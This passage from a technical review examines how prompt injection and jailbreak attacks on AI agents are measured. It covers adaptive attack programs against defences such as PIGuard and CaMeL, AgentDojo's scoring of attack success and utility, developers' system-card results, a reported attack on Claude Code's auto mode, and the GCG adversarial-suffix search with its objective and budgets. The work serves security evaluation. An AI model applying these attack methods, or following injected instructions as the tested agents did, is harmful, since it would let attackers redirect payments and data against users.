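| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing with it could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it.

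Adaptation may not explain the whole gap between the columns. The static figures come from one fixed template, while the rewriting program could make up to 800 queries per scenario and counted as successful if any one of them worked. However, when the program succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 46, depending on the defence.

As a group, the human attackers did better still. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the program faced, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people's attempts with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

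The competition's results also depend heavily on whether success is counted by submission or by scenario. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON therefore prevented about 96% of successful submissions, but it failed when counted by scenario because at least one attacker succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction cannot add a step to such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Their result is therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on wording, training or filters, but it provides little evidence about defences that restrict actions.

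### An attacker who sees only successes

Ma and colleagues did test defences that restrict actions, but with a much weaker attacker. Their program, AutoDojo, has no information about which defence the agent uses and receives only the success rate of each injection. In each of six rounds, a language model uses the earlier success rates to suggest why injections worked or failed, and writes a new one. The attacker also has no access to the user's request, so a single injected text has to work across different requests.

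They ran this against ten defences on five models, using 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR against PIGuard rose from 0.0% with the static attack to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, a language model that tries to remove injected instructions from documents, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. These figures compare one finished attack text with another, so repeated tries explain less of the difference than they might in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

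The cheap attacker was much less successful on stronger models. Its attack success rate against PIGuard was 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced the static attack's success rate to 0.0% but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo then reached 8.2% against PIGuard, which was higher than the static attack's rate with no defence, so the 0.0% result held only for the static attack.

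Some defences did withstand AutoDojo. With Progent, the permission system described earlier, the ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 8.2% under the static attack and 7.7% under AutoDojo, and utility fell by only 3.5 points. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. It kept both rates at 0.0%, but the agent's utility fell from 66.7% to 26.3%. ROPE, which blocks a sensitive action when its details come from untrusted text, also resisted the attacks well, with a smaller loss of utility, though four of the six people who developed AutoDojo helped to build it.

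To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a version of Progent with a cheaper auxiliary model than the one in the final test. An attacker who developed attacks against the tested version might do better. Progent had little effect on utility in the first benchmark, but on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%. Wang and colleagues had found a similar loss on tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads.

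AutoDojo sometimes scored below the static attack, mostly where the defence was weak. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo scored 52.4% and the static attack scored 58.6%. This happened because the program must return a new text, even if an old one works better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the relevant figure for each target is the higher of the two.

Attack success also depended on how much the user's request left to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three kinds on this basis. Some requests name the action and every detail, such as a new postal address. Others name the action but leave details to a document, as when a user asks an agent to pay a bill. A few leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases of the first kind,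 31.1% of the second and 54.2% of the third. When the user lets outside content decide the action, an injection does not need to look like an instruction, so a filter that searches for instructions can miss it.

The last figure comes from only 24 cases across four tasks, and one of AgentDyn's three sets of tasks did not follow the pattern. But the mix of tasks can clearly change the overall rate. The 28.0% against PIGuard is an average that mostly reflects the middle group. If the three groups had been the same size, the same attack on the same defence would have scored 34%.

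### Tests on more capable models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, made the cleanest comparison between old and new attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known injections much better than its predecessor.

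The team developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Because the test tasks were new to the attackers, the increase can't come from tailoring the attack text to particular tasks. The same attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and chat environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

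In a separate measurement, CAISI found that trying each of five malicious tasks 25 times instead of once raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%, a smaller increase than the new attacks had produced.

The model in those tests is now old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three more recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, and the study later added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or placing it in a standard template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A program that builds a tree of rewritten requests and follows the promising branches succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

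These rates have different denominators, because each request went through six fixed disguises but one tree search. The denominators don't explain the gap, because even if every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the disguises would have worked on 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

However, feedback may not have been the tree search's main advantage. About half of its successes on Fable 5 (247 of 477) came at the first step. Franco also tried a method that rephrases each request persuasively once, without using the reply. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, but on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, almost as many as the full search. An evaluator might call that attack non-adaptive, but it differs from an old template because a model writes new text for each request. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the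 rise.

Fable 5 also answered fewer of the adversarial prompts (56.1%) than Opus 4.8 (91.0%). Among answered prompts, the tree search succeeded about equally often on both (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that the attack's lower overall success rate against Fable 5 is largely due to more refusals. Refusing harmful requests is right, so this would be a fault only if Fable 5 also refused legitimate requests, and a set of purely harmful requests cannot show whether it does.

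OpenAI has tried to use adaptive attacks for defence. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while a group of defending models learned to resist it. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1, in a copy of an arena where people had competed to plant instructions in an agent's data. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed their attack program.

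OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also checked for excessive refusals and loss of capability, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

The 84% and 0.05% figures can't be compared as a before and after, because the first is a share of scenarios with indirect injections and the second is a share of attempts with direct ones. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

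The order of training also matters. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. It can still revise an attack after seeing a reply, but it has not been trained on this model's particular weaknesses. A harder test would train the attacker again, against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Zero successes in 720 runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which it chooses tools and runs them without asking the user first (The Next Web, *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*). Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026, which Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, took as a sign of great confidence.

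Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection against auto mode with Opus 5. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and measured an attack success rate of 0.00%, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

The two decimal places overstate the test's precision. If all 720 runs were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten repeats of each scenario always came out the same way, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound is probably between these two figures.

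Later that month Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same model in the same mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls him one of the most credible researchers in the field. Crosley reports that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three and four of five runs. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general attack success rate. The Wilson interval for three successes in five runs is 23% to 88%, but even its lower end is far above 4%.

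The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 4% bound applies to scenarios like the 72 in the test, as if drawn from the same source. Rehberger deliberately looked for a weakness, found one, and then counted how reliably it worked. In the notation above, the commissioned test estimated an average of r(a) over one set of attacks, and Rehberger found a single attack outside that set with a high r(a). Another 10,000 runs of the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the bound without making his attack any less likely to work.

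Publishing an attack changes both numbers, because people with much less skill can then copy it, while the developer can train against it, block it and add it to the next test. Static attack sets grow this way, which is one reason new systems do well on them.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be beaten at all. An operator may reply that nobody will run an attack for days, using the filter's scores and the agent's reasoning, to redirect one small payment. Many attackers are opportunists who reuse attacks they find online, and a defence that stops them is worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful but limited. Repeated failed attempts might also alert the operator before the attacker succeeds.

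Much of the evidence above, however, involves attackers with modest resources. AutoDojo needed six rounds and observed only its successes. Franco's attacks used open models running on local hardware. The attacks in CAISI's tests also worked on tasks they weren't designed for, so an attacker can search once and reuse the result many times. An attacker who targets a public product can practise on their own copy, where the victim's operator doesn't see the failed attempts. OpenAI did something similar with an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

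A near-zero success rate on a fixed attack set therefore does not establish robustness, but the attacker's resources still matter. PIGuard allowed 0.8% of AutoDojo's attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an operator who expects only attackers with few resources on that model could reasonably find that acceptable. (The figure was 1.8% with no defence, so most of the resistance came from the model.) The same filter allowed between 49% and 71% under the better-informed attacker of Nasr and colleagues, on other models.

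An evaluator can report how the ASR rises with the attacker's budget, and how many queries the first success takes. Some defences that eventually fail still differ in how many queries it takes to break them. In tests by Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Even 46 queries is a small number for an attacker who can practise in private, although these medians understate how much PIGuard slowed the attacker down because they leave out the scenarios in which the attack never succeeded.

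## Measuring prompt injection

Many of the attack success rates above come from the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for building and scoring its test cases. Later studies of indirect prompt injection often reuse this method, as Ma and colleagues did for AutoDojo.

### How a test case works

Each test case combines a user task with an attacker's goal. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker wants it to send money to a different account. The simulated bank's *state* consists of its balances, payments and files, and some files have gaps where the evaluator can insert text. The evaluator inserts the attacker's instruction into the bill, gives the agent the user's request, and lets it work until it stops. One program then compares the state before and after the run to check whether the agent paid the bill correctly,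 and another checks whether any money went to the attacker.

The benchmark also lists the tool calls that would solve each user task, so an evaluator can put the injected instruction somewhere the agent will read it. In the older benchmark that Shaw audited, most of the injected text never reached the agent.

Debenedetti and colleagues use fixed programs to judge runs because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model scoring the run. However, someone has to write each check by hand.

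The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. The cases are far from independent, since an agent that carries out an attacker's goal in one case will often carry it out in others.

### Three measures that can come apart

Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
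- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which the agent solves the user task correctly, without any adversarial side effects.
- The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

In an invented example, an agent pays 80 of 100 bills correctly when there is no attack. The evaluator then adds an instruction to each bill telling the agent to send €10 to a stranger.

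| What the agent did | Cases | Attack succeeded | Counts towards utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only the bill | 50 | No | Yes |
| Paid the bill and the stranger | 20 | Yes | No |
| Paid only the stranger | 10 | Yes | No |
| Paid nobody | 20 | No | No |

Benign utility is 80%, the targeted ASR is 30%, and utility under attack is 50%. In 20 cases the agent obeyed the attacker and still finished the user's task, so the user may not notice anything wrong. Some evaluators count these cases toward utility. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) defines utility under attack as the share of cases in which the agent completed the user task, regardless of side effects. By that definition, utility under attack would be 70%, which would make the attack look much milder.

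The 20 cases in which the agent paid nobody do not raise the targeted ASR, but they would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore sometimes report the untargeted attack success rate, which is one minus utility under attack, or 50% here. A filter that stopped the agent at every planted instruction would bring the targeted ASR to zero and the untargeted rate to 100%.

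An agent can also complete only part of the attacker's goal. One goal in AgentDojo is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The ASR for this goal was 0% on GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two things.

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can also occur because the agent hesitates to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence that turns text into images, reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default system prompt. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

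In AgentDojo, benign utility and utility under attack can differ even when attacks have no effect, because the first counts each user task once and the second counts it once per attacker goal. Banking has 16 of the 97 user tasks (16%) but 144 of the 629 pairs of user task and attacker goal (23%). Suppose an agent completes 90% of banking tasks and 50% of all others, with or without attacks. Its benign utility is 56.6% and its utility under attack is 59.2%, so the attacks appear to raise utility. *Render Before Reading* avoids this problem by removing the injected text and running the same pairs again.

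### Two scorers, two success rates

AgentDojo's checks work because its tools allow only a limited set of actions. An agent with a command line can do almost anything, so it is harder to write a rule that recognises every way an attack can succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 attacks, and scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini classified each log by whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. A rule-based check searched for concrete traces, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server.

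With no defence, the judge flagged an average of 19.6% of runs as compromised across the models, and the rules flagged 15.4%. These averages are fairly close, but the two scorers often disagreed about individual runs. Across all runs, including those with defences, at least one scorer flagged 9,595, and both flagged only 5,206 of those (54%). The researchers read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge flagged a run, the agent had usually started on the attacker's goal without finishing it. When only the rules flagged a run, the agent had usually done something routine that happened to match a rule.

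The choice of scorer can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable than Llama 3.1 8B according to the judge (12.6% against 22.0%) but more vulnerable according to the rules (19.6% against 13.9%).

It isn't clear whether 19.6% is too high or too low. On 219 runs that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 compromised ones, which suggests the true rate is higher. But this sample was chosen to include many disputed runs. On a broader sample of 2,996 runs, the judge's rate was 19.5%, and the majority vote of three models from different companies gave 17.6%. The majority vote agreed closely with the human labels, so the single judge seems to have counted too many successes on the broader sample.

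Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of runs for every model. Counting refusals would therefore suggest that these agents had almost no resistance, even though about 80% of attacks failed. Agents sometimes recognised an attack without formally refusing. In the human-labelled sample, which includes runs with defences, people judged that the agent had recognised and declined the injected instruction in 34 of 211 runs.

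GPT-5 behaved much like the agent that paid both the bill and the stranger. According to the judge, injections compromised 26.3% of its runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that it often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of its task. Their utility measure does not account for side effects, so a compromised run can still count as a success. If every compromised run counted as a failure, GPT-5's utility under attack would be at most 73.7%.

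Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs reached a spending limit and stopped early. The study warns against treating this as evidence of robustness.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. The researchers ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing agent program, then replayed attacks that had succeeded there in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 22.4% of the 456 replays succeeded. Some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second run in Mini-SWE-Agent too, since they were selected for having succeeded once.

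### Real applications

Benchmarks use applications built for testing, which may be easier or harder to attack than real ones. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 real-world applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack. The real applications were more vulnerable than those researchers typically use. Simple wordings also worked better than complex ones, so an evaluator who tests only sophisticated attacks may underestimate the risk.

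The study made 143,745 queries, exactly 37 × 185 × 21, so it seems to have tried each combination once. For a conclusion about real applications in general, though, the sample size is closer to 37.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish prompt injection results in the *system card*, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. In February 2026 Anthropic broke down the results for Claude Opus 4.6 by the environment the agent worked in, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The attacks came from Shade, an adaptive program made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade never succeeded in coding tasks, even with 200 attempts per goal. When the agent used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, Shade succeeded in 17.8% of cases with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

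The difference in ASR between the graphical interface and coding may be due as much to the attacker as to the interface. Anthropic had replaced the attacker in the graphical test with a stronger one, because the old one no longer succeeded against its previous model, but it mentions no such replacement in the coding test. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also had an ASR of 0% in the graphical interface. Anthropic adds that real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the test scenarios were simple and the agent could always find the injected text.

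Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports the share of attempts that succeeded in each test and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, with at least one success in 13 of 40 scenarios. *Probes*, which inspect tool results for injected instructions, reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. In a web browser, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, with at least one success in 11 of 129 scenarios. None succeeded in auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. By the 3/n rule, ten attempts per scenario could still produce a success in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

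None of the prompt injection tables for Opus 5 gives benign utility with the safeguards on, so readers cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic did report that an update to its browser safeguards led to 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic. With the update, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios instead of 1. That difference could be due to chance, but the count also rose for two older models, from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 8.

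OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the model resisted, rather than the share that succeeded. Resistance to indirect injection is 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and resistance to direct injection is 99.99%, so GPT-6 Astra's attack success rates are 0.21% and 0.01%. These are averages per query, and the attacker was GPT-Red. OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train the model, so the model may be less resistant to attackers with a different style.

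### One attempt and many

If every attempt on every scenario had the same independent chance of success, the formula for k attempts would predict the many-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate. The table compares this prediction with the measured rate. All the Claude results use extended thinking. The last two rows come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, a shared test organised by Gray Swan.

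| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Predicted share of scenarios broken | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 9% |
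| Opus 5, IPI | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The prediction is too high in every row. The reason is clearest for Opus 5 in the graphical interface, where all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts (0.54%) came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 7.5% of attempts on that scenario and in none of the 2,600 attempts on the others, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe either case.

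Every 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 in the graphical test is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that this test also had 14 scenarios and that Shade broke 11 of them. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, Shade would have needed only about eight attempts per scenario to break 11. But it failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three.

Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. An attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it, and variations on an ineffective one tend to fail too. Successes therefore cluster in a few scenarios.

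An operator needs both rates, because the rate per attempt hides a scenario that fails regularly, and the rate per scenario doesn't show whether the attacker needed one attempt or 200. The two can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

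Researchers also define an attempt differently. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several fixed wordings and count a case as a success if any one works. On GPT-4o, choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the ASR by about 10 points over the best single wording. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts each complete restart of a search program as one attempt, even though one search may involve many queries.

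### Comparing developers

GPT-6 Astra's ASR of 0.21% and Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the IPI benchmark don't show which model is safer, because they come from different tests. OpenAI used its own attacker and scenarios, while the IPI benchmark uses a fixed list of human-written attacks. Anthropic's results with Shade can't be compared with OpenAI's results with GPT-Red for the same reason.

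The IPI benchmark provides a better comparison because all models face the same attacks. It builds on a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose organisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The benchmark's developers selected 1,130 attacks from a new set of 28 scenarios, choosing those that worked across several models. Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases on Opus 5, 16.5% on Muse Spark and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, they succeeded in 3.1% of cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more often than with 15 attempts on Opus 5.

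This is good evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have safeguards, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude. But the size of the advantage depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt and 10 times after 15 attempts. The list also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which an attacker with a specific target would look for. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because participants had used that model to develop the attacks.

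Comparing cards from the same developer can be just as misleading. Shade broke none of the coding scenarios on Opus 4.6 and 13 of 40 on Opus 5, but Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, so these results don't show that the newer model is weaker. The fair comparison is within one card, where the same attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5. Even this may overstate the improvement, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on a previous set of models and it may have been better at exploiting their weaknesses. Both companies also drop tests that their models have come close to solving, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years.

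A low attack success rate on one benchmark may reflect a narrow selection of attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the text and whether the attack leaves the user's task intact. Across nine benchmarks combined, 13% of the possible pairings of categories from different dimensions never occurred. When the researchers modified 40 of AgentDojo's office cases to cover other kinds of attack, they found successful attacks that the original cases had missed.

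### How to record a prompt injection test

A false positive is harder to define for prompt injection than for most attacks, because the same text can be an attack or a legitimate instruction. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user wants a summary, but follow it if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter whose only input is the document cannot distinguish these cases.

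A complete record of an indirect injection test therefore has five parts:

- Success event: the agent carries out the attacker's goal, according to a check on the final state or the log of its actions. Partial success gets a separate count.
- Denominator: all attempts in which the agent read the planted text and, as a second rate, all pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, with the number of attempts per pair.
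- Benign control: the same user tasks, run equally often with the defence on and the planted text removed, plus tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document.
- Utility measure: the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects, next to its benign utility.
- False positive: the defence blocks an action or withholds text that the user's request and the operator's rules allow. This includes a filter that deletes a legitimate instruction without warning, even if the agent never refuses anything.

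## Measuring adversarial suffixes

Testing an adversarial suffix usually requires judging the model's reply, whereas a prompt injection test can often check whether money moved or a file changed. The search that produces the suffix doesn't make this judgement, because it optimises a simpler objective.

### What the search optimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the suffix search mentioned earlier. The attacker chooses an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends". If x is the prompt with its suffix and y is the chosen opening, the program looks for the suffix that minimises

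L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model's reply begins with y. The attacker is betting that a model that has started to comply will continue. The opening repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise produce a "Sure" by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

At each step, the program uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each of the suffix's 20 tokens would affect L, and lists 256 promising replacements for each token. It tries 512 of these single-token changes on the model and keeps the best one. The original search ran for 500 steps, so it tried 256,000 candidates.

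A model can give the target opening a high probability and still refuse the request. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that Google's open model Gemma 7B often did this, refusing immediately after the opening.

### New requests and other models

The attack success rate (ASR) for GCG can be measured on the model and requests used in the search, on new requests, or on other models. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests and succeeded on 56%. They also searched for a single suffix for 25 requests at once, which succeeded on 88% of those requests and 84% of 100 new ones. The shared suffix may have done better because the search tested each candidate on up to 25 requests, which takes far more computation.

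Suffixes optimised for a single request can be much harder to reuse than suffixes optimised for many. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence paper, added single-request suffixes to other requests and measured success rates below 1% on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Mistral 7B, suffixes from a search of only ten steps worked on 30% of other requests. *AnchorRep* attributes successful reuse to insufficient safety training. But a suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised for many requests at once worked on 98% of new requests on Vicuna 7B, so the attacker's search method also matters a lot.

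*Transfer* is success on a model that the search did not use, such as a closed one. In a 2023 test by Zou and colleagues, the better of two suffixes found on Vicuna models succeeded on 34.5% of 388 new requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude 2. Without any suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests. When the researchers tried up to four suffixes per request and counted any success (ASR at k = 4), the rates were 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Longer searches did not always help. Transfer improved during the first half of one search and then declined, as the suffix became too specialised to the models used in the search.

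*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested transfer on newer models by placing GCG's strings around an instruction in an agent's data. Injections optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack's overall success rate on Qwen3-4B was lower, at 23.0%, because the transfer test included only cases in which the injection had already worked on the source model.

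However, *SlotGCG* (2026) reports strong transfer across a group of models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its method also searches for the best places in the request to insert the tokens. A comparison can mix direct attacks with transferred ones. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) runs a new search for each request on open models but uses suffixes found on Vicuna for closed models, and it labels both "GCG". A lower GCG success rate on a closed model may therefore reflect the weaker attack rather than a safer model.

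### The cost of a success

Researchers also use the name GCG for searches of very different sizes, so a defence that stops a small GCG search may not stop a large one. Nguyen and colleagues ran 250 steps with 512 candidates each, half the original budget. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) used ten steps with 128 candidates each, 1/200 of the original budget.

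Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose reporting how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. They estimate that running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, and add up the operations over the whole attack. To succeed on half the requests, GCG needed an average of 20 trillion operations per request on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion on the 7-billion version. Ready-made jailbreak templates needed 8 trillion and 23 trillion, respectively.

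The 20-fold increase in compute for GCG overstates how much harder the larger model was to attack. The model is about 15 times larger, so each step takes about 15 times more compute, and the number of steps hardly changed. By the paper's formula, 400 trillion operations are enough for only two or three steps. Either many of the requests needed little help from a suffix, or the judge, a general model with 8 billion parameters, counted responses as successes too easily.

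An evaluator can also divide the time and money spent on all searches, including failed ones, by the number of successes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a GCG search for one case took about 1.5 hours on a high-end GPU and succeeded 23.0% of the time, or 6.5 hours per success if the attacker uses each injection once. TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites readable text, took 0.6 hours and succeeded 44.6% of the time, or 1.3 hours per success, but it also required paid calls to GPT-5. A GCG search for strings that work across many tasks took 21.9 hours, but an attacker who used the result 100 times at its success rate of 24.1% would need only 0.9 hours per success.

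### How the success test changes the answer

The simplest test looks for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any reply without one as a success. A classifier instead learns from labelled examples. *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, helped to standardise this approach. A graded rubric asks a language model to score several qualities of the reply. In the rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the judge decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

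z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 on both qualities just fails. They applied all three kinds of test to the same GCG attack on 50 requests, with a classifier from Huang and colleagues rather than HarmBench's:

| Success test | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
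|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Graded rubric | 18% | 34% | 28% |

Qwen3 looks far more vulnerable than Llama 2 when success is measured by refusal phrases. Under the rubric, the attack succeeded on 14 requests for Qwen3 and 9 for Llama 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Phrase matching can also miss successes. When the attack reworded requests persuasively, all 50 of Vicuna's replies were successes under the rubric, but only 46 were under phrase matching. The other four presumably contained a stock phrase, such as an apology, alongside a real answer.

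Adversarial suffixes can produce replies that are hard for judges to classify. The search optimises only the opening of the reply, and the suffix makes the prompt unlike ordinary text, so the rest of the reply may be garbled. A garbled reply contains no refusal and may repeat alarming words from the request. A judge trained on fluent answers and clear refusals can mistake those words for harmful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this shift in the style of replies as one reason judges fail. It also finds that, among replies a first judge had flagged, human readers did not consistently rate those from longer optimisation as more harmful.

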